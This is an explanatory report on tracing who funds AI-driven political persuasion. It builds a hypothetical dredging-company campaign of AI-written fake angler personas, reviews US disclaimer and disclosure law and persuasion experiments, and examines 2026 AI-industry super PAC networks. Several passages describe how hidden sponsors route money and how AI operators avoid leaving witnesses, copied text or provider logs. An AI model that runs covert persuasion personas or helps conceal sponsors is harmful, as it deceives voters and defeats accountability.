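# Who is behind AI-driven political persuasion: tracing sponsors through intermediaries

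## What does it mean to know who is behind a political message?

AI-driven political persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to write, voice, target or deliver messages that aim to change what people think about a candidate, a law or a public question. Some of these campaigns name their backers. Others use fake personas, hired firms and organisations with bland names, so people cannot tell who wanted the message sent. AI is only part of the difficulty, because in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, political money passed through nonprofits, companies and consultants long before software could write a convincing post.

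The sponsor of a campaign is the person or body that ultimately pays for or directs it. Anyone between the sponsor and the audience is an intermediary, and the series of intermediaries is a chain. Attribution means identifying, with evidence, who made, operated or sponsored the campaign. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes two real cases, a Kremlin-backed network of AI-generated American personas that the Justice Department disrupted in July 2024 and a Chinese operation using ChatGPT that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026. An invented case is easier to start with because every link is visible.

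Walter Dunn owns a company that dredges gravel out of rivers. A federal agency has proposed a rule that would let him dredge more. His congresswoman, Baker, opposes the rule and is up for re-election. Dunn gives $2 million to a nonprofit, Citizens for Open Rivers, which hires a consultant. The consultant buys a subscription from a software company whose AI writes posts in the voices of local anglers and retired boatmen and publishes them from 400 accounts. Joan, a voter, reads a post from "Pete", who says he has fished the river for thirty years and has had enough of Baker.

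Asking who is behind Pete could mean asking who made the message, who operated the campaign, or who sponsored it. An AI model wrote the message from instructions the consultant typed. The consultant operated the campaign, or perhaps the software company did, depending on who controls the accounts. Dunn sponsored it. Joan could learn any one of these things without getting closer to the others. Suppose the social network traces all 400 accounts to the software company's servers. That finding would be solid enough to justify closing the accounts, but the software company has only the consultant's name and credit card on file and may never have heard of Dunn.

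Investigators of computer break-ins faced the same problem earlier. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. A Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group has hijacked her computer. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

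Log files and subpoenas might lead from San Francisco to Arkansas to Greece, but log files cannot settle whether a complaint over dinner amounts to an order. Lin concludes that attribution to the responsible party involves legal and political judgment as well as facts, and that the kind of attribution worth seeking depends on what the person asking wants to do. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) similarly separates gathering technical evidence from deciding whether a state bears responsibility under international law when governments hire out their propaganda.

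The dinner also shows that one person can pay for a message while another directs it. American law recognises this in places. An advertisement that an outside group pays for counts as "coordinated" with a candidate if, among other conditions, the candidate requested or suggested it, or had a material part in decisions about its content, audience or timing. Coordination does not require a formal agreement, according to *Making independent expenditures*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission, which administers federal campaign finance law. So if Baker's opponent had asked for the Pete posts, the opponent would have directed a campaign that Dunn paid for, and a full account of its sponsorship would have to name both.

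### Disclaimers and disclosures

Campaign finance law has two ways of attaching a name to a message, and the Congressional Research Service's *Online Political Advertising* warns that people often confuse them. A disclaimer is a notice on the message itself that identifies who paid for it. A disclosure is a report of donors or spending that someone files with a public authority. (An AI label, a notice that software made or altered the content, is a third thing. Pete's posts could carry one and Joan would still have no idea who paid.)

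Suppose Citizens for Open Rivers buys an ordinary online advertisement urging people to vote against Baker. The advertisement must carry the group's full name, a street address, telephone number or website, and a statement that no candidate authorised it. Joan learns that the group exists but does not learn about Dunn, because the disclaimer has to name only the organisation that paid for the advertisement.

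Disclosure can also reveal some of a group's donors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019), a group that spends more than $250 in a year on advertisements of this kind must report each quarter. It must also report within 48 hours if it spends $10,000 or more up to 20 days before an election, and within 24 hours if it spends $1,000 or more after that. The reports must name certain donors who gave more than $200, and since a 2018 court ruling these groups have had to name more donors than before. Dunn might therefore appear in a filing, but Joan or a reporter would still have to look for it.

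According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), even a complete filing generally shows only which people or organisations took part in a transaction, not their motives or, in some cases, where the money originated.

Pete's posts are harder to fit in than the advertisement. Under the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, an online message counts as a "public communication" only if someone places or promotes it for a fee on another person's website, app or platform. Nobody paid the social network to carry Pete's post, so by that wording, the post appears to need no disclaimer, however much the nonprofit paid the consultant to have it written.

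### The organisations that hold the money

Five legal forms come up often. The limits in the table come from the Congressional Research Service and *PACs, Super PACs and More* by the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants more disclosure. PAC stands for political action committee.

| Form | What it is | Money it may take | Donors the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate committee | The candidate's own campaign organisation | $3,500 per person per election in 2025–26; nothing from company or union treasuries | Anyone who gives more than $200 |
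| PAC | A political committee separate from the candidate's own campaign | $5,000 a year per person; generally nothing from company or union treasuries | Anyone who gives more than $200 |
| Super PAC | A PAC that gives nothing to candidates and spends independently of them | Unlimited, including from companies and unions | Anyone who gives more than $200, though the donor may be another organisation |
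| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | A "social welfare" group, after a section of the tax code | Unlimited | Usually nobody, unless it pays for certain election advertising |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | An ordinary business form that shields its owners from the company's debts | Whatever its owners or customers pay in | It has no donors to report, and some states keep owners' names off the public record |

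A 501(c)(4) suits Dunn because it can take all $2 million and generally need not tell the public where the money came from. Since 2020, it has also not had to name donors in its annual tax return, though it must keep their names in case the tax authority asks for them. Election spending cannot be its primary purpose, which many people interpret as a limit of half its budget. Political spending whose original donors are hidden from the public is usually called dark money.

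Citizens for Open Rivers can add another step by giving the money to a super PAC. The super PAC reports every donor, as the law requires, but the donor it reports is Citizens for Open Rivers. This makes the nonprofit a pass-through entity, one that takes in money and hands it on under its own name. Every filing is accurate, but none names Dunn, the original source. The Campaign Legal Center reports that nonprofits of this kind have increasingly paid for election spending through super PACs instead of buying advertisements themselves, and that some super PACs have drawn the vast majority of their funds from such nonprofits. Eric Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, sees donors combining several such methods, including more online spending that no rule covers.

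The Federal Election Commission (FEC) receives these filings and enforces the law that requires them through civil penalties. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and any substantive decision needs four votes. *Federal Election Commission* (R. Sam Garrett, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, records that the commission fell below four members on 30 April 2025 and had two by that December. Without a quorum of four, it cannot issue rules or enforce the law, although the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The FEC's website showed that it was still waiting for a quorum after a Supreme Court ruling of 30 June 2026.

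The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 adds a second system for foreign sponsors. It covers people who do political or publicity work inside the United States at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign government, party or company, or almost any person living abroad. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agent must register within ten days of agreeing to the work and before starting it, file updates every six months, and label the material. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison. The statute also covers agents who work through another person, so hiring a subcontractor does not by itself avoid the law. Exemptions include private, nonpolitical commercial activity.

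If Dunn's company were Canadian, the consultant might have to register, but might not know that the company was Canadian or that Dunn was involved.

### Three kinds of message

Legal disclosure requirements depend heavily on a message's wording and medium. Dunn's $2 million could pay for three different kinds of message in the same week.

One is express advocacy, which unmistakably urges people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate. Some phrases qualify automatically, such as "Smith for Congress" or "defeat" beside a candidate's photograph. Other messages qualify if a reasonable person could read them only as a call to elect or defeat someone. The FEC treats the author's intent as irrelevant, which makes the test easier to apply to AI-written text because nobody has to work out whose intention a generated sentence expresses. When a group pays for express advocacy without coordinating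 with a candidate, the payment is an "independent expenditure", and the reporting schedule above applies.

Issue advocacy praises or criticises a politician or a policy without asking for a vote. "Call Congresswoman Baker and tell her to stop blocking river jobs" is issue advocacy. Nobody has to report it to the FEC unless it counts as an "electioneering communication", a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that refers to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. Even then, groups can often leave out donors who did not give specifically for those advertisements. The electioneering rule would not apply if Pete said the same sentence on a social network the night before the election.

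The third kind involves no candidate. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it usually has to let the public comment, and Dunn's consultant can have the AI write 20,000 comments in favour of dredging, each in the name of a different angler. Campaign finance law does not cover these comments. The GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the governing statute does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to check the identities of those who do. Agencies also handled duplicates differently. Some posted every copy, and one posted a single example with a count, so a visitor to the website could easily misjudge who had commented or how many people had. The agencies carried out all eight of the GAO's recommendations, which concerned explaining to the public how comments get posted and did not require agencies to find out whether commenters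 exist.

### Why name the sponsor, and why not

The Congressional Research Service lists three purposes the Supreme Court has accepted for these requirements: informing voters, deterring corruption or its appearance, and helping to enforce the law.

Joan might give Pete's complaint less weight if she knew that a dredging company had paid for it. FARA rests on the same idea, that people can judge a message better when they know its source.

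The argument from corruption concerns what the winner of the election owes, and to whom. If Baker loses, Dunn can tell her successor what he did while keeping it secret from the public and investigators. The argument from enforcement is the most practical of the three. Federal law bans foreign nationals from spending money on American elections at any level, and nobody can apply that ban to a donor they cannot identify. For all of these purposes, the name that matters is Dunn's. The software company's name would help a platform close the accounts but would do very little for Joan.

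The main counterargument is that anonymity protects people with unpopular views. Lin, who wants attackers caught, grants that tools for hiding one's identity online can do good when they protect people in politically controversial debates. According to The Regulatory Review, the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech, and US courts distrust disclosure rules that frighten people out of speaking.

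One of Dunn's own employees might post under a false name that the dredging is ruining the river. She has a good reason to hide, and the argument for anonymity applies to her much better than to Dunn. She conceals only who she is, while his campaign also misrepresents how many people agree with him. But a rule that made every account holder give a real name would probably expose her before it exposed him, because she has no nonprofit or consultant whose name she could give instead.

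## What does AI change about hidden political persuasion?

Walter Dunn could have paid people to write as Pete, as sponsors did before chatbots existed. AI helps him if it persuades Joan better than those people would, or if it leaves fewer traces leading back to him. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI is in large experiments, but the traces are harder to study because a campaign that leaves none doesn't appear in the data.

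### Persuasion in experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted ratings about 12 points more than in a control group that had no such conversation. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence was more persuasive than telling them to use stories or moral appeals.

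A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, depending on the model, so a Pete who answers Joan's replies would probably move her more than a Pete who only posts. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Dunn's consultant could therefore skip buying data on individual voters, which would leave a record, and lose little persuasive effect.

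In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations shifted preferences more than researchers usually find video advertisements do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

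The newest experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to compete with AI models at persuasion on British policy questions, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders in the more skilled groups. Effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, measured against a non-political chat.

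| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the debaters' gap but did not close it. The coached debaters tied with the AI once the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The researchers think volume explains most of the AI's lead, because the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect. People could barely tell which claims were false.

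The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They raised the average gift by about 7p compared with the control chat, while the AI raised it by about 21p.

But in a follow-up with the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

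None of these experiments shows how many people would have such a conversation without being paid. The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, but Joan can stop replying to Pete after one message. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted, whereas Joan thinks Pete is a fisherman. It isn't obvious whether knowing this made them easier or harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive, which suggests that knowing may matter less than one would guess.

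A hypothetical calculation shows why exposure matters so much. Suppose Dunn's software messages 50,000 voters and 500 of them stay for a full conversation. If each of the 500 moves 12.9 points, the average shift across all 50,000 is 0.13 points that day. If the shift among the 500 falls to 1.9 points each several months later, the overall average is 0.02. These averages depend heavily on the 1% response rate, which I made up for Dunn's case. The 12.9 and 1.9 come from the experiments, which don't provide a response rate.

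### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads. Deck (2026) reports these figures in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting the journalism institute Poynter.

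The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published running totals of spending on AI ads during the year. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) adds up spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact for ads that carried an AI notice, ads that journalists or AdImpact had identified as AI-made, and ads that the project's own coders flagged and its team then confirmed. The total was about $20 million in May, just under $80 million in early September, and $137 million, across 220 ads, by 11 October.

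The totals measure what advertisers paid to show the ads, not what they paid for AI. An ad can qualify because it uses AI in place of stock footage of a handshake, as Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, or because it uses AI to attribute invented words to an opponent. Wesleyan calls its count an underestimate because much AI use can't be seen on screen. Even so, $187 million is only about 1.6% of the $11.6 billion in ad spending that AdImpact projected for the whole election cycle, according to TV Technology's *Study: 2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend*.

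By October, Republican advertisers accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to such ads. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans said the ads were cheaper and easier to make. Some of the gap between the parties could come from how the ads were counted, because a coder will notice a fabricated video of a senator sooner than a script that a chatbot drafted. But a survey of political consultants also found more Republicans than Democrats using AI daily. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 83% of the consultants in that survey used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier.

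In 2024 only a handful of candidates used AI. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) reported that three AI companies had sold to campaigns only on condition that the public would never find out. By 2026 many campaigns were willing to show that they used AI, although only 27% of the ads in Wesleyan's October count carried an AI label.

The sponsors behind the $187 million are the easier ones to trace. Someone paid for airtime or placement, so these ads would usually need a disclaimer, even if it named only a group like Citizens for Open Rivers. The total would not include Pete's posts.

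### What investigators lose

If Dunn's consultant had run the campaign ten years ago and wanted 20,000 conversations with voters, each as long as the typical one in the 2026 experiments, the typing would have taken about 4,700 hours. That is four weeks of full-time work for 29 people.

The 29 people are witnesses. One of them might quit over unpaid overtime and call a reporter. They probably never heard Dunn's name, but any of them could name the consultant, and a prosecutor could then question the consultant under oath. With AI, the consultant can do the job alone, and everyone who knows about it has a reason to keep quiet.

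Investigators also lose copied text as evidence when campaigns use AI. Hired writers with a quota reuse sentences, and finding the same sentence on 40 accounts is good grounds for treating them as one operation. Sometimes the sentence also appears in an older campaign whose operator is already known. AI can word every post differently at almost no extra cost. Investigators can often still group the accounts by shared servers, sign-up dates or posting hours, but they are more likely to lose the link to an older campaign.

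Losing language errors as a clue matters less. Mistakes typical of Russian speakers used to suggest who might have written a post, but a chatbot can now write clean English for anyone. Such mistakes were always weak evidence, because they pointed to the writer's first language, not to who paid, and a careful operator could fake them.

Replacing staff with AI also leaves fewer financial records. Twenty-nine salaries produce bank transfers, tax forms and probably an office lease, while a software subscription is one line on the consultant's card statement. An auditor checking the consultant's books would once have seen an operation far too big for a firm that claimed to do "media strategy", but now the books might look normal.

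All four losses concern the operator. AI does not hide Dunn's payment to the nonprofit or the nonprofit's payment to the consultant, and the records of those payments are what lead to the sponsor. But it has become harder to notice that there is a campaign worth tracing and to find the first person in the chain to question.

### What investigators gain

If the consultant uses a hosted model, which runs on the AI company's computers, that company has the email address on the account and a record of the internet addresses that connected to it. It may also keep logs of the prompts. These could be better evidence than a witness, because the consultant might have briefed human writers aloud but has to type his instructions to a chatbot, such as to write as a retired boatman, blame Baker and leave out the dredging company. If he pastes in a memo from Dunn, any log of that prompt would contain the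 sponsor's words. Such a prompt could also help show that a campaign was coordinated with a candidate.

Payment records link an AI account to a card or a company. In Dunn's case, though, the account belongs to the software vendor, which uses it for all its clients. The AI company can therefore identify only the vendor, and an investigator who wants the consultant's name needs both companies to cooperate before either deletes its logs.

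A determined operator can avoid the AI company by downloading an open model, which anyone can run on their own machine. It is partly unclear whether this makes the operator less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a modified GPT-4o that ran on OpenAI's systems, so this setup would still have left an account in the provider's records. An operator who wanted no records would have to build the second model from an open one too, or accept an effect nearer 6 points, which is still more than the random online workers achieved in the later study.

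### Conversations that nobody else can see

Everyone who sees a television ad sees the same ad, so a reporter can record it, the opponent can answer it, and Wesleyan's coders can add it to a list. Joan's conversation with a chatbot is stored on her phone and in the operator's logs, and the next voter's conversation is worded differently. Outsiders therefore have no public ad to check for the name of whoever paid.

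Deseret News (2026) reported in May that AI chatbots were already giving out candidates' talking points in private text messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations also hold two-way AI conversations. A reporter would need voters to share their messages to find out what such a chatbot tells people, and one voter's messages would not show whether it argues something different to her neighbour. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A fact-checker has a fair chance of seeing a false claim in a broadcast ad, but in a private conversation the voter has to catch it herself.

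This part of AI persuasion weakens outside scrutiny the most, and its 41% to 52% advantage over a fixed message gives sponsors a reason to prefer it.

### How much does it matter?

Sceptics have a good argument that better writing does not make it any less difficult or expensive to get a political message in front of people. Most of the AI influence campaigns that companies and researchers have exposed drew small audiences, often with clumsy content. Fears about AI in the 2024 elections also far exceeded the harm it did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argued that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Its cases included a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

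The midterms give the sceptics more support. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the ads, but his win is hard to reconcile with the idea that fabricated video decides elections. Voters also aren't seeking out political chatbots in large numbers. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and research finding that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgments.

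An AI system can now beat world-champion debaters and professional canvassers in text, so the objection about quality no longer holds. The clumsy campaigns of earlier years are a poor guide to what a competent operator could do now. The objection about reach mostly stands. Hackenburg and colleagues accept it, noting that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does and that platforms' identity checks may keep AI away from the people it is meant to persuade.

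The small audiences of exposed campaigns are only limited evidence about undetected ones. An operation with no copied text and no staff to talk to reporters is less likely to be exposed. This makes the effects of hidden campaigns uncertain, but it isn't evidence that any of them worked.

Needing fewer staff and having fewer witnesses may matter more to Dunn than the extra persuasion. He needs Baker to lose one seat, and if the race is close, a small shift among a few hundred voters could be enough. He also wants to influence the dredging rule, and his 20,000 invented anglers would not have to persuade any voters to do that.

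## How does money reach a campaign without its source showing, and how has it been exposed?

Even if Pete's posts take little work to write, Dunn still has to pay Citizens for Open Rivers, which has to pay the consultant. Both payments leave bank records, but the public sees only filings. American donors have several ways, many of them legal, to keep their names out of those filings or delay their disclosure until it is too late to matter.

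### Giving through a nonprofit

Citizens for Open Rivers can act as a pass-through entity and keep Dunn's name out of a super PAC's reports, but this can be illegal depending on how he gives. Federal law forbids people to make a contribution in someone else's name, to lend their own name for one, or knowingly to accept one. A person who gives someone else's money in their own name is a straw donor. If Dunn tells the nonprofit to pass his $2 million to a particular super PAC, he has arguably made the contribution himself in the nonprofit's name. If he gives because he likes the nonprofit's work, and its director later decides to support the super PAC, the contribution is the nonprofit's. The filings are the same in both cases, so an investigator needs messages or testimony showing what Dunn and the director said to each other to tell a crime from an ordinary donation.

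The nonprofit also has to register as a political committee and name its donors if electing or defeating federal candidates becomes its major purpose. To avoid this, Citizens for Open Rivers would want to spend a good part of its budget on something else, such as leaflets about the benefits of dredging.

Nonprofits used to be able to hide their donors even more easily. Under a 1980 FEC regulation, a group that bought its own election ads had to name only the donors who had given for the specific ad it was reporting, and hardly anyone gives money for a specific ad. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, challenged the regulation over the 2012 Senate race in Ohio, where the nonprofit Crossroads GPS had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. At a fundraiser that August, Karl Rove, the Republican strategist who had helped start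 Crossroads, described a donor who would give $3 million for the Ohio race if others matched it. Crossroads named no donors in its reports on the Ohio ads.

A federal judge struck down the regulation in 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in *CREW v. FEC* in August 2020. The appeals court read the statute as covering donors of more than $200 who gave to influence federal elections and those who gave to support independent expenditures in general. Under that reading, a donor no longer needs to have had a specific ad in mind to be covered, so a gift like the one Rove described would be hard to keep out of a report.

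The ruling covers groups that pay for independent expenditures themselves. A nonprofit that only gives money to a super PAC makes no independent expenditure, so it doesn't have to file this kind of report or name its donors in one. This may be one reason nonprofits have moved their election money into super PACs, though doing so also lets them avoid running a campaign themselves. Dunn could also give to a nonprofit that buys its own ads and not mention elections when he gives.

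### Giving through a new company

Dunn could instead form a company, put $2 million into it and have the company write the cheque. If he formed it in Delaware, where the public record of a new company does not include its owners, the super PAC would report an unfamiliar company as the donor.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans pull cash through shell company acting illegally, complaint says* (2024), a company called Ardleigh Impact formed in Delaware in October 2023 and gave almost $2.6 million to half a dozen Republican-linked committees the following February and March. Campaign Legal Center found no sign that the company had done any business before the gifts, and argued in a complaint to the FEC that someone else must have supplied the money.

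Democratic primaries have produced similar complaints. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Secretly Funded Pop-up Super PAC Targeting Colorado* (2026) concerns Mile High Accountability Project, a super PAC that spent $485,000 supporting a candidate for a House seat in Colorado. Of that money, $470,000 came from a corporation, U.S. Accountability Project.

In both cases the evidence is an inference from timing. A company breaks no rule by spending its own earnings, but a months-old company with no customers is unlikely to have earned $2.6 million. That seems a good enough reason to investigate, but it can't identify who put the money in or prove intent, and FEC commissioners have disagreed about how much evidence of intent they need. A single bank statement could show where the money came from, but a watchdog group has no power to demand one.

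### Spending after the last deadline

Super PACs have to report their spending quickly, but those reports do not list their donors. PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a website that lists new filings every 15 minutes, shows the spender, the race and the amount, often within a day of the payment. Donors appear in periodic reports, and the last one before an election covers money received up to the twentieth day before the vote. A candidate's own committee must report large late donations within 48 hours, but a super PAC does not have to. It can take $5 million nineteen days before a primary, spend all of it on ads and name the donor only after the vote.

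A Republican primary in Kentucky in May 2026 involved the same timing, along with a new nonprofit and AI-generated ads. Mohapatra (2026) traced the filings in an opinion article for the local news site LINK nky. On 13 March an Ohio lawyer filed to create a Delaware nonprofit, Tamarack Aspen, Inc. Three days later Kentucky 4th PAC registered with the FEC, giving a mailbox in a Staples store as its address. It had nothing to report on 15 April. In the first weeks of May, Tamarack Aspen gave the PAC $6.7 million, and the PAC spent nearly $6.8 million on the race between Representative Thomas Massie and a challenger whom President Trump had endorsed. On 4 May Massie called one ad an "AI generated lie".

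Mohapatra faults the PAC for skipping a report due on 7 May. But that report would have covered money received up to 29 April, and she dates the nonprofit's gifts to May, so the PAC could have filed on time without mentioning them. Voters could have learned that Kentucky 4th PAC paid for the ads and, from a label, that the ads used AI. Even the later filings lead only to Tamarack Aspen, which has a Delaware registration, a Texas address at a shipping centre and no public business.

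Lead Left PAC took advantage of disclosure deadlines more than once in the same spring. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026), it spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas before it was three weeks old. NOTUS, a Washington news site, described the group as having ties to Republicans. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* cites media reports that Republican-affiliated groups may have paid for the ads to help Democrats they thought they could beat in November. If so, the "Lead Left" ads shown to Democratic voters were paid for by the other party's allies. The Campaign Legal Center concedes that the law does not prohibit timing donations this way, and its complaint concerns whom Lead Left paid.

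### One fund, several names

A super PAC can also give money to other super PACs, and the notice on an ad has to name only the one that paid for it. A single super PAC can therefore fund ads aimed at Democrats under one name and at Republicans under another. Committees under common control have to list one another when they register, but voters would have to look up the registrations to see the connection, and some committees may leave it out. Campaign Legal Center (2021) filed a complaint against 23 super PACs, including established ones tied to the leadership of both parties, for allegedly concealing their affiliations.

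The AI industry's political money is the clearest current example. Two networks spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence how governments regulate AI. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, gets most of its money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other network centres on Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants more safety rules, and its best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic. Donors on both sides have a financial interest in the rules they are trying to shape.

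In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Money from Leading the Future paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Money from Public First Action paid for ads supporting two Texas candidates, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four ads mentioned AI.

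| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where most of the super PACs' money comes from | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Think Big: $20 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC: $15.4 million, plus about $4 million through a third super PAC, Public First |
| Super PAC for Republican candidates | American Mission: $20 million | Defending Our Values PAC: $7.9 million, plus $300,000 through Public First |
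| Donors named in federal filings | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million; smaller gifts from other individuals, many of them Anthropic staff |
| Known only from announcements | A network total of more than $140 million by April 2026 | A total of $80 million by June 2026; $40 million from Anthropic, in two gifts |

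The amounts sent to each super PAC come from Koltai's reading of the filings. Leading the Future's donors are easy to find because it is itself a super PAC. A voter who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future, and with one more search can find the gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, with dates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists these gifts. Two searches are therefore enough to identify the people who paid for nearly all of the network's election ads.

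The rest of the network's money is harder to trace. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported an April announcement that Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. According to Citation Needed, the three main super PACs have together reported about $81 million from outside the network, so filings don't account for at least $59 million. Some of that may be pledges, or may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that campaigns against stricter AI rules and does not have to name its donors.

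Announced totals are easily mistaken for filed ones. Koltai writes that FEC filings show $125 million from the network's main backers. But Leading the Future's report to the FEC (2026) shows $50.3 million received by the end of 2025, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles filings, gives $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. The $125 million matches the total the committee announced for the second half of 2025, and NOTUS (2026) reported that this total included nonprofits. Nobody outside the network can check the difference between the announced and filed totals.

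Most of the election money in the Public First network can be traced only as far as its nonprofit, Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by 30 September, according to Transformer, and about three-quarters of it came directly from the nonprofit. The PAC's filings list some individual donors, such as Anthropic's Jan Leike, who gave $100,000, and Public First PAC's filings list others. In the second quarter, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

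Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are public because the company announced them: $20 million in February and, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported, another $20 million in July. But Anthropic stipulated that the group cannot use the money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Public First Action sent its super PACs $24.3 million, and if it kept to that condition, all of it came from other donors, whom filings do not name. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by the end of June, which leaves about $60 million from other sources. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* had criticised the group for not naming its donors earlier in the year, when it had passed much less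 to its super PACs.

The condition on Anthropic's gifts also restricts less than it appears to, because money that pays for a nonprofit's staff and issue campaigns frees other donors' money for super PACs. Outsiders cannot inspect the nonprofit's accounts to trace the money. Similarly, Build American AI's donors could be paying for work that the named donors to Leading the Future would otherwise have to fund.

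The networks opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Think Big spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million for him. Voters could trace the attacks on Bores to a handful of named investors and executives, but could trace the ads praising him mostly to Public First Action. They could learn even less about who was behind Build American AI's issue campaigns.

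Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's giving to both sides at over $180 million. It compares the effort with the cryptocurrency industry's campaign spending, which Leading the Future openly took as its model. Late in the year, Leading the Future added a super PAC called Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres and began running ads in mid-October. Transformer shows it spending $2.5 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while its reports up to 30 September list no donors and no money raised. Its likely backers were easy to guess from its link to Leading the Future, but Kentucky's voters could not guess who was behind Tamarack Aspen.

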